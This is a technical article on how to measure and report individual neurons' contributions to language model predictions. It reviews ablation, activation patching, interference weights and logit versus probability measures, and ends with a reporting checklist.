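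In *DePass*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) follow each component's output through one run of the model. They split the stream into parts, such as one per neuron in a layer and one for everything else, and pass each part separately through the remaining layers. They hold the attention scores, the normalisation scales and the activations of later neurons at their values from the run. Each part's final share of the logit includes what later components computed from it, and the shares add up exactly to the logit.

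A later neuron's activation depends on all the parts together, so Hong and colleagues need a rule for dividing its output among them. They take the dot product of each part with the neuron's input weights and apply a softmax. In the erasure example, this assigns 73% of Q's output of −3 to P and 27% to the embedding. P's overall share comes to −0.19, although its measured total effect is zero. Even a part with no influence on Q would receive some of Q's output, because a softmax never gives a share of exactly zero. The sum is exact, but the individual shares depend on the rule. Freezing the attention scores also leaves out any influence a neuron has on where later heads attend.

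Hong and colleagues tested DePass on Llama-2-7b-chat by ranking the model's heads and MLP neurons and then switching some of them off. Accuracy on factual questions and on the name-completion task fell more sharply when they removed the components DePass ranked highest than when they removed those ranked highest by activation size or gradients. Removing the components DePass ranked lowest reduced accuracy less than removing those ranked lowest by the other methods. This is good evidence that DePass finds important neurons, but its ranking could be correct even if the shares it assigns don't match measured effects.

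Both methods return one net number per neuron and token, which can hide strong effects that cancel. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues examined this in a small network that recognises handwritten digits (*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, 2026). One neuron fired strongly on images of a 3 but had little net effect on the score for "3". When they separated the 16,384 paths from this neuron to that score, they found strong positive and negative effects that almost cancelled. These effects were about as large as the neuron's effects on the scores for "8" and "9", where its net effect was large.

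### What an ablation can prove

Apart from changes in the scale, the total effect of removing a neuron is its direct effect plus all the resulting changes in what later components contribute. An ablation measures only this sum. A large total effect can come entirely from later components, so it doesn't show that the neuron promoted the token directly, or even that its direct contribution had the same sign. The total effect can also be small when the direct contribution is large, because changes in later components can offset it.

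Averaging over prompts doesn't solve this. In the study of addition, removing some neurons increased the average logit difference in favour of the right answer but lowered accuracy, perhaps because a few prompts gained a lot while others didn't. Subtracting the neuron's output from the final stream only, with the scale fixed, isolates the direct effect. But this gives the logit contribution again, so a match confirms the calculation without testing whether the neuron mattered.

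Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component with a high direct effect and perfect self-repair is irrelevant, or important but replaceable. The two versions of neuron Q suggest that the answer depends on how the repair happens. In both, P contributes 2 to the "tea" logit, and removing P leaves that logit unchanged. When Q is an erasing neuron, it cancels P's contribution in the same run, so P never raises the final logit. When Q is a backup neuron, P supplies 2 of the final logit of 3, and Q would supply that 2 if P were removed.

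## Are the largest contributions the ones that matter?

For some neurons, the largest contributions are the ones that matter. The best-known example is neuron 892 in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large, often called the "an" neuron. Researchers found it in 2023 while studying how the model chooses between "a" and "an", a choice that depends on a word the model hasn't produced yet.

Their prompt was about picking fruit and ended with "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave " an" (the token includes the space) a probability of 64%. With "lemon" in place of "apple", it predicted " a". The researchers then used activation patching. They reran the lemon prompt, each time giving one component the activation it had on the apple prompt, and measured how much of the original logit difference between " an" and " a" this restored. Neuron 892 alone restored 50% of the difference. The whole MLP block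 around it, with 5,120 neurons, restored 49%, so the other neurons added nothing on balance.

The neuron's logit weights fit this result. Its output weights match the vector for " an" better than those of any other neuron in the model, and " an" is one of a few tokens whose logit weights are well separated from the rest of the vocabulary's. The researchers ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text and found that the more strongly the neuron fired, the more often " an" was the top prediction. At the highest activations, " an" was always the top prediction.

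The researchers then looked for other neurons that matched one token much better than any other neuron did. Neuron 1921 in layer 28 met this condition for " though", but its activation was a far less reliable sign that the model would predict that token. The neuron also raises the logit of " however", which can then become the top prediction instead. So the researchers added a second condition, that the neuron should match its token much better than it matches any other token. In all five neuron-token pairs that best met both conditions, activation was strongly related to prediction.

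Even so, the researchers gave several reasons why a neuron that closely matches a token might fail to predict it. Attention heads or a group of weaker neurons could produce the token without that neuron. The neuron could also raise other tokens at the same time, or later layers could cancel its output. The five pairs were the clearest the researchers could find in a model with about 184,000 neurons, so they are weak evidence about the typical neuron.

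### Prediction and suppression neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, searched more systematically, without choosing a token in advance. They took five GPT-2 Medium models that differ only in their random seeds and compared every neuron's output weights with every token's vector. They then looked at how the resulting values were distributed. Kurtosis is high when a few values lie far from the rest, and skew shows on which side they lie. Together with the variance, these statistics pick out three types of neuron:

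| Type | Distribution of logit weights | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | A few tokens far above the rest | Raises the years from 1700 to 2050 |
| Suppression | A few tokens far below the rest | Lowers tokens with an opening parenthesis |
| Partition | Two large groups of tokens, one raised and one lowered | Raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers the others |

Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the network onwards, and suppression neurons suddenly become much more common near the end. This pattern held in all five models and largely held in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In one of the GPT-2 models, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons had close counterparts in the other four. Almost all of those in the later layers belonged to one of the three types.

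A suppression neuron for years fires far more often when the next token is a year. Anyone who looked only at its activations would probably conclude that it predicts years, but its logit weights correctly show that it lowers their logits. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the neuron fires when a year is plausible but not certain. The models contain many prediction and suppression neurons for the same group of tokens, and the researchers think that these combine into a better-calibrated estimate. If so, a neuron that subtracts 2 from the logit of "1970" may be correcting for other neurons that added too much, and its contribution alone doesn't show whether the model gives a year a high probability.

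This classification uses only the weights, but *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) gives some evidence that it corresponds to what neurons do. The paper examines neurons that earlier researchers had linked to specific concepts. Those researchers had found that ablating the neurons made the model worse at producing knowledge about the concept. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

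Most neurons don't have such a peaked distribution. Avrahamy and colleagues argue that a neuron with low kurtosis often mixes several concepts, and they developed a method that splits its weight vector into parts with higher kurtosis. They tested this on neurons' input weights by having a language model describe each part, then checking whether text that fitted the description activated the neuron more than other text. It did for 46–71% of the parts, depending on the model and layer, compared with 17–25% for a random baseline. They also tried a much simpler method, which splits a neuron's list of top tokens into successive groups, starting from the top. On Gemma-2-2B, this did no better than chance. The test measures what activates a neuron, not what it adds to the logits, but it suggests that sorting a mixed list of tokens by eye may be unreliable.

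### Weights that nothing uses

A large logit weight may also have no function. The first hints came from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which trained sparse autoencoders on the MLP activations of a one-layer model and found a feature that fires on Arabic script. Most of the feature's logit weights form a broad hump around zero, while a small, separate group of Arabic tokens has much higher weights. A matching feature in a second model, trained from a different random seed, had similar weights for the Arabic tokens but nearly unrelated weights in the hump. Bricken and colleagues suggested that the hump was "weight interference", connections that would ideally be zero but that the model can't set to zero.

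They named three ways logit weights could overstate a feature's effect. The weights might be too small to matter once multiplied by the activation. The feature might fire only where other components have already made its top tokens extremely unlikely. Or the scale of the final normalisation might vary too much to treat as fixed. They then removed the Arabic feature while the model processed real text, and the model's predictions of Arabic characters got worse, as the logit weights had suggested. From this and similar checks, they concluded that none of the three problems arises in practice.

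Neurons in the same model were much harder to interpret. The neuron whose activity was most similar to that of the Arabic feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Russian and Korean tokens have some of its largest logit weights, while its weights for Arabic tokens are only slightly positive on average. When one of the researchers scored features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which, the median feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0.

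*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains where unused weights come from. Its toy model passes 100 features through 20 dimensions. The model gives each feature a vector in the smaller space and adds up the vectors of the active features. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of that sum with the feature's vector, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero. The model is supposed to return every feature unchanged, so each feature should affect only itself. But the effective weight from one feature to another is the dot product of their vectors. At most 20 vectors can be perpendicular to each other in 20 dimensions, so many of the weights between unrelated features can't be zero.

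The same thing happens with five features in two dimensions, where the model can arrange the feature vectors as the corners of a regular pentagon. Each feature then has a weight of 1 to itself, 0.31 to its two neighbours and −0.81 to the other two. If only feature 1 is active, the weights produce 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A bias of −0.31 and the cut-off at zero remove everything except feature 1, which comes out at 0.69. The −0.81 weights have no effect on this output, although they are almost as large in magnitude as feature 1's weight to itself.

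Interference does harm when features 1 and 3 are active together. Each reduces the other to 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them, receives 0.31 from each. After the bias and the cut-off, the model returns only feature 2, which wasn't active. If features 1 and 3 rarely occur together, this mistake does little harm overall, and the benefit of storing five features in two dimensions outweighs it.

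As the number of features grows, the squares of a feature's weights to the other features have a larger total. For n vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, the squares of a vector's dot products with all the others add up to at least n/d − 1, averaged over the vectors. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, this minimum is 4, while the square of a feature's weight to itself is 1.

The same limit applies to a neuron's logit weights. A neuron in GPT-2 Small has 768 output weights, which determine all 50,257 of its logit weights. Training can't adjust the logit weights one at a time, so a neuron trained to raise the logits of a few tokens will also raise or lower the logits of many others whose vectors overlap with theirs.

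To see whether such weights are always small enough to ignore, Olah and colleagues built a second toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated task. The useful and useless weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them. The researchers describe their note as preliminary and ask readers to place low confidence in it. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reproduced the behaviour in a toy model of the same kind, with 128 × 128 weights. Its method learns which weights matter, keeps the highest-ranked ones and sets the rest to zero. With a suitable number of weights left, the loss was lower than in the full model, as one would expect if some of the discarded weights did harm.

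### A small language model, weight by weight

In 2026, Turner and colleagues at Anthropic looked for interference weights in a tiny but real language model. It has one layer, a residual stream of 256 numbers, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. They trained it on English text and code and left out normalisation, so each logit is exactly the sum of what the model's components add to it.

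They first replaced the MLP's neurons with the features of a transcoder, a separate network that learns to reproduce the output of an MLP block using features of which only one or a few are active at a time. They then multiplied out the model's matrices to get a separate weight for every pair of units, such as an input token and a logit, or a feature and a logit. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million direct connections. The weights from a token or feature to the logits correspond to a neuron's logit weights, because both are computed by multiplying a fixed output vector by the unembedding.

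Turner and colleagues scored the connections in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much removing a connection would change the model's predicted distribution, approximating the KL divergence as half the variance of the connection's contributions. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when they remove the connection, so a harmful connection has a negative score.

Their main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which appeared in capitals in the title of a paper. After "IN", the model correctly predicts the last token, "E". Yet none of the three paths to the logits scores "E" highest. The top token is " Mrs" for the direct path from the current token and its position, "ely" for the attention path, and "ATION" for the MLP path. All three paths give "E" a fairly high score, so it has the highest total. As a made-up example, if each path adds 5 to its own top token, 3 to "E" and −1 to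 the other two paths' top tokens, then "E" totals 9 and each top token totals 3, even though the three largest contributions all go to the wrong tokens.

The direct path combines the weights from the token and from its position. The largest weight from the token "IN" alone favours "utions", as in "solutions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so whenever this weight changes the prediction, the prediction gets worse. The weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Other components make "utions" so unlikely here that raising its logit has almost no effect, which is the second problem Bricken and colleagues had described.

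This also explains why training leaves such a weight in place. If "utions" has a probability of one in a million after "IN", removing the weight can lower the loss by at most about a millionth of a nat, and it would disturb other connections that share the same 256 dimensions.

When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped out of the top ranks and "E" rose to second place, behind "T". The other leading tokens were also capital letters that could plausibly continue a word. The two rankings differ so much because the weights are fairly similar in size. The median weight from "IN" is about a third of the largest, but the median effectiveness is 10,000 times smaller than the largest. Effectiveness grows with the square of the weight, so a weight a third as large reduces it only ninefold. Most of the gap comes from the probability the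 model assigns to each token after "IN".

For other units, the largest weights are the useful ones. One feature fires on Chinese text. Its largest weights raise the Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin many Chinese characters, and its strongest negative weights lower tokens such as " European". These weights help the model a great deal, and sorting by effectiveness hardly changes the list. A third unit, which responds mainly to the ends of French and other European words, falls between these cases. Its largest weights raise Arabic-script tokens and are useless or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves these tokens down but leaves other harmful weights mixed in with the helpful ones.

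Large weights can also cancel each other. One feature fires on newlines in blocks of computer code, but the largest positive weights into it come from positions in the text. The same positions also affect the feature through attention, in almost exactly the opposite way, so the two effects together add little more than a constant. The most effective inputs are negative ones, which stop the feature from firing on other kinds of white space.

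Over the whole model, effectiveness was a much better guide than size. Among 1,111 sampled connections, the most effective ones were all helpful. In each of the six groups into which Turner and colleagues divided the connections, the most effective helpful one scored at least ten times higher than any harmful one. Helpful and harmful connections were mixed together at moderate effectiveness. The researchers also removed connections from the model, starting with the least effective:

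| Connections removed | Connections left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

For comparison, the full model's loss is 3.38 nats, and assigning every token equal probability would give 8.32. Removing connections by size increased the loss much more at every stage.

The model can therefore do without most of its connections, but the 50 million left in the last row are still 17 times as many as its original parameters. In a random sample of 7,765 connections, nearly half helped on average, most of them only slightly. About 2.4% of the connections accounted for 90% of the total help. The total harm from the harmful connections was less than a tenth of the total help.

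These figures may not apply to neurons in ordinary models. This model has no later layers that could use or cancel a unit's output. It also has no normalisation, so entropy neurons couldn't exist in it. Its sources are tokens and learned features, whereas a neuron often mixes several concepts. This mixing probably makes a neuron's largest weights harder to interpret, because a token that makes sense for one concept may be implausible when the neuron fires for another.

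Larger models won't necessarily have less interference. The tiny model has 16 tokens per residual stream dimension, while GPT-2 Small has 65 and Llama-3-8B has 31. The difference between features and neurons may also be smaller than it seems. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". In one of its examples, several features for the word "red" were close to combinations of a few neurons, although each feature had a clearer meaning than the neurons it combined.

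### Neurons in larger models

Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison of size and effect for neurons in a large model, but several recent experiments test parts of it. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, checked whether logit weights predict measured effects in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They selected sparse autoencoder features whose top tokens were similar, such as "cold", "frozen" and "freezer". They removed each feature on the prompt where it fired most strongly and let the later layers recompute. The logit of its top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer. For features of similar size without a coherent list of tokens, the median change was 0.02 to 0.13.

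This is good evidence that logit weights carry information even when other layers follow. But Liu and Deng measured only the size of the change in one logit, not its direction or the change in probability, and a feature's strongest prompt exaggerates its usual effect. The results also apply less to early layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features in the first layers had coherent top tokens, but more than half did in the last layer.

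In some networks, a single neuron's contribution matters a great deal. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studied a transformer that solves Sudoku puzzles and found last-layer neurons tied to individual cells. The experiment used 1,000 boards on which two cells each had only one possible digit, so the model could correctly fill in either one next, and it split its probability roughly evenly between them. Setting the neuron or neurons for the preferred cell to their mean activation lowered the correct digit's logit by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit for the other cell rose by only 0.66. The probability fell so far because another move was almost as likely. On a board where one digit's logit was 20 above every other, the same drop would have barely changed that digit's probability.

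Other researchers have looked for neurons that matter without using logit weights to select them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. The method ranks neurons by gradients, which can include a neuron's effects through later layers. On questions that require the model to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons that represent the state, and they could change the answer by changing these neurons. A neuron that represents "Texas" could matter for the answer "Austin" mainly through later layers, and a ranking by logit contribution would then miss it.

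*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) compared similar rankings with causal tests in Pythia-1B, which has about 131,000 MLP neurons. The final circuit contained 18 of them, all among the top 35 on two different gradient-based scores. However, the researchers used one of these scores to choose which neurons to test, so they could have missed important neurons with low scores. That score gives too little weight to neurons that act through later MLP blocks. An alternative score that includes those blocks shared 42 of its top 50 neurons with it, but only 356 of its top 1,024.

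Another response to interference is to trust only the most extreme weights. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) use this approach to describe transcoder features in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They keep a token only if its weight is at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the average, depending on the model. They also run the model to check that the tokens that are supposed to activate a feature do so. They have no such check for the tokens a feature promotes, and warn that these may be noisy.

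A strict threshold removes many accidental weights, but it can also remove useful ones. The weights from "IN" in the tiny model are roughly normally distributed, and the largest of 4,096 such values is typically about 3.6 standard deviations above the average. A threshold of 4 standard deviations would therefore probably have excluded "utions", but also "E", which has a smaller weight.

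## What should be reported beside a logit contribution?

Researchers measure a neuron's effect on a prediction in at least seven ways. All of them compare the model's output with and without the neuron, but they measure different things and often give different results.

| Measure | Question it answers | Adds up over neurons? |
|---|---|---|
| Logit contribution | How much did the neuron add to this token's score? | Yes |
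| Centred contribution | Did it add more to this token than to the average token? | Yes |
| Logit difference | Did it favour this token over one particular rival? | Yes |
| Change in log-probability | By what factor did the token's probability change? | No |
| Change in probability | How much more often would the model produce the token? | No |
| KL divergence | How much did the whole prediction change? | No |
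| Change in loss | Did the model get better at predicting the actual text? | No |

Centred contributions add up only if one subtracts an average with the same weights for every neuron. The KL divergence is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a change is helpful or harmful. The change in loss is the only measure here that depends on which token actually came next. At a single position, it is minus the change in that token's log-probability.

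### One neuron, seven measures

For example, a model with a four-token vocabulary might receive the prompt "The train to the coast was". The neuron has an activation of 2 and is in the last MLP block, so no later layer responds to it. For now, we hold the normalisation scale fixed.

| | late | delayed | full | purple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit without the neuron | 5 | 4.5 | 3 | −5 |
| Logit with the neuron | 6 | 6.5 | 0 | −2 |
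| Probability without the neuron | 0.574 | 0.348 | 0.078 | 0.000026 |
| Probability with the neuron | 0.377 | 0.622 | 0.001 | 0.00013 |
| Logit contribution | +1 | +2 | −3 | +3 |
| Contribution minus plain mean | +0.25 | +1.25 | −3.75 | +2.25 |
| Contribution minus probability-weighted mean | −0.04 | +0.96 | −4.04 | +1.96 |
| Contribution minus that of "delayed" | −1 | 0 | −5 | +1 |
| Change in log-probability | −0.42 | +0.58 | −4.42 | +1.58 |
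| Change in probability | −0.197 | +0.274 | −0.077 | +0.0001 |
| Change in loss if this token comes next | +0.42 | −0.58 | +4.42 | −1.58 |

The neuron cut the probability of "late" by a third and moved it from first place to second, because it added more to the logit of "delayed" than to that of "late". Yet it added 1 to the logit of "late", which is more than it added to the average token, and it raised the logit of "late" relative to "full" by 4. A paper could report any of these increases and conclude that the neuron promoted "late".

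Which token the neuron affected most also depends on the measure. "Purple" received the largest positive contribution and would come first in a list of the neuron's top tokens, yet the model would still produce it only about once in 8,000 times. "Full" had the largest change in log-probability, and "delayed" the largest change in probability.

The KL divergence is 0.20 nats, which is how much removing the neuron would raise the average loss if the next token followed the probabilities in the finished run. If it followed the baseline probabilities, removing the neuron would lower the average loss by 0.38 nats. We therefore need to measure the loss on real text to find out whether the neuron helps.

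### Logits or probabilities?

Researchers who divide a model's output among its components must choose which output to divide. The main argument for logits, besides the fact that they add up, comes from the 2017 DeepLIFT paper. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a classifier whose single logit is the sum of two inputs. Both inputs are zero at the reference, where the probability is 0.5. If the first input is 50 and the second stays at zero, the probability rises to almost 1, and the first input gets credit for an increase of 0.5. If both are 100, the probability is again almost 1, but each input gets credit for only 0.25. The first input's score is halved even though its contribution to the logit has doubled. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this misleading when people compare scores across inputs, so they explain the logit instead.

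The halved score still carries information. When both inputs supply 100, removing either one changes almost nothing, and anyone predicting the effect of removing one should know that. Saturation is a problem when comparing how strongly two components pushed the output, but it is relevant to whether the output would have been different without one of them.

The case against logits is that one can change them without changing what the model does. Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas did this in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, with the altered image classifier from the earlier discussion of shift invariance. They took VGG19, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and added the same amount to every logit. The amount depended on the activations at the top left of the last pooling layer.

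Lerma and Lucas then applied Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image with the most influence on a chosen score. They used it to locate a soccer ball and then a maze in one photograph, and a dog in another. For the maze, the original classifier's heatmap followed lines drawn on the grass. The heatmaps computed from the altered model's logits highlighted the upper left corner each time, while those computed from its probabilities did not change. Further training wouldn't repair the model, because the loss doesn't depend on the added amount and gives no gradient to remove it. They suggest that something similar could therefore arise by accident.

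This attack works only on single logits, because the added amount and its gradient cancel in a logit difference. A logit difference also doesn't saturate when the model is confident, but the researcher has to choose which logit to compare against.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) explains a single logit and leaves out the softmax. The method starts from the target token's unembedding vector and propagates it backwards through the network. One backward pass gives every neuron and attention head a share of the logit, including an estimate of what it contributed through later layers. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues stop at the logit because the gradient of the softmax vanishes when the model is very confident, and because any error in approximating the softmax would spread through the rest of the calculation.

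They admit that this choice misses suppressing components. To test the method on completing a sentence with the right person's name, they switched the components of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct back on in order of their scores. With only about 0.001% of the components on, the answer's probability was already above 140% of its usual value, and it then fell as opposing components returned. This fall counted against the method. They attribute it partly to using logits, which don't reflect a component's effect in lowering competing tokens, and partly to errors in their approximation.

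Their example of a missed mechanism is a group of attention heads called negative name movers, but these heads lower the logit of the answer itself, so they should receive negative scores. A clearer example is a component that lowers a rival's logit without changing the answer's. In the worked example, a neuron that only subtracted 3 from the logit of "delayed" would get a score of zero for "late", although it would raise the probability of "late" from 0.57 to 0.86.

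### Scoring neurons by log-probability

Early work on individual neurons used probabilities. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) looked for neurons that express a fact by adding up the gradient of the correct answer's probability as each neuron's activation was raised from zero to its actual value. Since only one neuron changes at a time, the exact result is the answer's probability at the neuron's actual activation minus its probability at zero activation. This difference includes any effects through later layers.

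That takes several runs of the model per neuron. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a faster estimate, which multiplies the neuron's activation by the gradient at that activation. For "late" in the worked example, this gives −0.23, reasonably close to the exact −0.20. The estimate is much less accurate when the model is confident. If a contribution of 5 raises a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.993, as in an earlier example, the estimate is 0.03 and the true increase is 0.49.

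Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, proposed the increase in log-probability instead. Let h be the residual stream entering a layer, A the output of that layer's attention block and v the vector that the neuron adds. The neuron's score for token w is

score = log p(w | h + A + v) − log p(w | h + A)

They get both probabilities by applying the unembedding and the softmax to the residual stream at that layer, as in the logit lens. Their baseline is therefore the prediction at the neuron's layer, whereas the worked example uses the final prediction without the neuron. The two baselines can differ greatly because later layers may make a very unlikely answer almost certain.

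To test the score, they collected factual questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. For each question, they picked the ten MLP neurons with the highest scores, set their parameters to zero and ran the model again. They did the same with seven other scores. Here is the average probability of the correct answer afterwards, for some of them:

| Score used to pick ten neurons | GPT-2 Large | Llama-7B |
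|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Increase in log-probability | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Increase in probability | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Log-probability from the neuron's vector alone | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Size of the activation | 8.6% | 22.9% |

In both models, choosing neurons by their increase in log-probability picked out the ones whose removal did the most damage. This method also came first when the damage was measured by the answer's rank or log-probability. Removing the neurons that fired most strongly made the correct answer slightly more likely.

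Yu and Ananiadou describe the score in the fourth row as similar to direct logit attribution. It applies the softmax to the neuron's vector with nothing else in the stream. Apart from a constant, this equals the change in log-probability the neuron would cause if every token had been equally likely beforehand. The gap between this row and the second therefore measures how much the real baseline improves the choice of neurons. The improvement was a modest 1.6 percentage points in Llama-7B and 0.2 in GPT-2 Large. A better baseline may matter more for describing a neuron's effect than for picking the ten strongest neurons.

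In Llama-7B, scoring neurons by the increase in probability selected only neurons from layer 23 onwards, while scoring them by the increase in log-probability also selected some from as early as layer 17. To see why, Yu and Ananiadou moved from the stream's starting vector to its final vector in 60 equal steps. The log-probability of the answer rose roughly steadily over the first 40 steps, but most of the rise in probability came in the last 20. A neuron that makes an answer a hundred times likelier while it is still very improbable therefore gets a probability score of almost zero, even if later neurons need its contribution to make the answer the top prediction.

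Comparing the total of the positive scores with the total of all the scores also shows how much the neurons cancel each other out. For questions about languages, the positive scores of Llama-7B's MLP neurons summed to 77.4, but all the scores summed to only 2.5. These totals are approximate because changes in log-probability don't add exactly. A neuron with a score of 0.5 looks much more important when compared with the overall total than with the positive total.

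Papers don't all compute the log-probability increase the same way. *NEAT* (2025) lists it among its baselines but computes it by ablating the neuron and measuring the change in the model's final output. This includes the responses of later layers, which Yu and Ananiadou's formula leaves out. A paper that reports a log-probability score should say which of the two methods it used.

The same idea applies to a bias added directly to the logits. Cohen and colleagues adapted models by learning one number to add to each token's logit. To interpret the result, they used changes in log-probability rather than the learned numbers. They let the adapted model generate text, recorded how much the bias had changed the log-probability of each token it produced, and scored each token by averaging these changes over all the places where the model had produced it.

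For the bias trained to improve accuracy on mathematics problems, the scores were very different from the raw bias values. After centring, no token had a bias below −0.00025, yet 5,602 of the 5,739 tokens that appeared in the text became less likely on average, one of them by 3.36 nats, because the bias had raised a small number of other tokens. Raising some of those tokens made no practical difference, since the original model gave them almost no probability. This score could be used for neurons too, but a token that never appears in the text gets a score of zero whatever its bias.

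### What replaces the neuron?

"Without the neuron" can mean several things. The logit contribution compares the neuron with an activation of zero. An ablation can also use the neuron's average activation over a large body of text, or its activation on another prompt. Suppose that the neuron in the worked example has a mean activation of 1.5, and that it reaches 4 on the prompt "The train to the airport was". Here are the results for "late":

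| Replacement activation | Probability after replacement | Change due to the neuron | Change in lead over "delayed" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.574 | −0.20 | −1 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 (mean) | 0.436 | −0.06 | −0.25 | 0.008 |
| 4 (other prompt) | 0.182 | +0.19 | +1 | 0.11 |

The neuron lowers the chance of "late", barely changes it or raises it, depending on the row, and all three results are correct. Compared with not firing at all, the neuron makes "late" less likely. Compared with its usual behaviour, it has little effect specific to this prompt. It fires less here than on the airport prompt, which makes "late" more likely than if it fired as much as it does there.

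Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly better justified than zero, because an activation of zero has no special meaning. This reason applies less to neurons than to attention heads, since for many neurons zero means that the neuron isn't firing. But if a neuron fires at about the same strength on nearly all text, most of its output acts as a constant that later parts of the model may rely on. Zeroing the neuron can then do damage that has little to do with the prompt.

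They generally recommend using a second prompt that differs from the first in one chosen respect. For example, a model should complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Replacing activations from this prompt with those from "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark, while using activations from an Italian version of the sentence finds components that deal with the language. A component that behaves the same on both prompts will show no effect, however much it contributes to the answer.

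The direction of the replacement matters too, because it determines whether the experiment tests if a component is necessary or if it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there raises the logit of "Prize" only if it receives both words. Replacing the activations of either the head or the neuron in the "Nobel Peace" run with activations from random words stops the model from predicting "Prize", so both are necessary. In a run on random words, inserting the neuron's activation from "Nobel Peace" is enough to make the model predict "Prize", while inserting the head's has no effect, so only the neuron is sufficient.

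Some researchers add random noise to the input, then restore selected activations from the normal run to see which ones bring the answer back. Zhang and Nanda (2023) advise against this in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* because the noise can push the model into states it never reaches on real text. In GPT-2 Small, the noise made an attention head that helps with the name-completion task look harmful.

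Zhang and Nanda also compared ways of measuring the result. They recommend the logit difference over the probability of the answer, partly because probability can miss components that work against the answer. When they made the second prompt by swapping the names, the logit difference and the KL divergence detected both of GPT-2 Small's negative name movers, but the probability detected only one. With noise instead of swapped names, all three measures detected both, so the evidence from this experiment is only one head. But the problem should be expected whenever the answer's probability is already near zero, because a component that lowers the answer's logit can't then reduce the probability much further.

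Counting how often the top prediction changes is an even cruder measure. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) argues that the logit difference shows more accurately how well an intervention worked. On its name-completion prompts, the correct name's logit was on average about 3.5 higher than the wrong name's, a difference that makes the correct name 33 times as likely. An intervention that halved this difference on every prompt would cut the ratio to about 6 without changing which name ranked first. In the worked example, setting the neuron to zero changes the top prediction, but setting it to its mean does not.

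### A checklist

Most of what a reader needs comes from the same run as the logit contribution, so reporting it takes little extra work.

- Give the token's baseline probability and its probability with the neuron. In the worked example, these are 0.57 and 0.38 for "late", and a reader who sees them will not take the contribution of +1 for a promotion.
- List the main rivals and what the neuron added to each. A reasonable rule is to include every token with a probability above 1% either with or without the neuron. The second condition matters for tokens like "full", which the neuron removed from contention.
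- State whether the scale of the final normalisation was fixed or recomputed. If the scale in the worked example were 10% smaller without the neuron and the normalisation had no bias, "late" would have a baseline of 0.59 instead of 0.57. For an entropy neuron, almost the whole effect can depend on this choice.
- Measure the total effect for any neuron before the last MLP block, since later layers may cancel or replace what it wrote, and say what replaced its activation. This needs another run, which is cheap for one neuron but not for every neuron in a model. For a full ranking, one can use an approximation and check part of it. Jantsch and colleagues compared their scores for 1,024 attention heads with exact patching and found a correlation of 0.80, with 14 of the top 20 heads in common.
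- Report the neuron's typical activation as well as its activation on this prompt. The mean and a high percentile over ordinary text are enough to show whether the example is a normal case or the strongest that anyone could find.
- Say how many prompts the result covers, how they were chosen and how much the effect varied. If the neuron raised the token's probability on some prompts and lowered it on others, give the share of each, because an average near zero would hide both.
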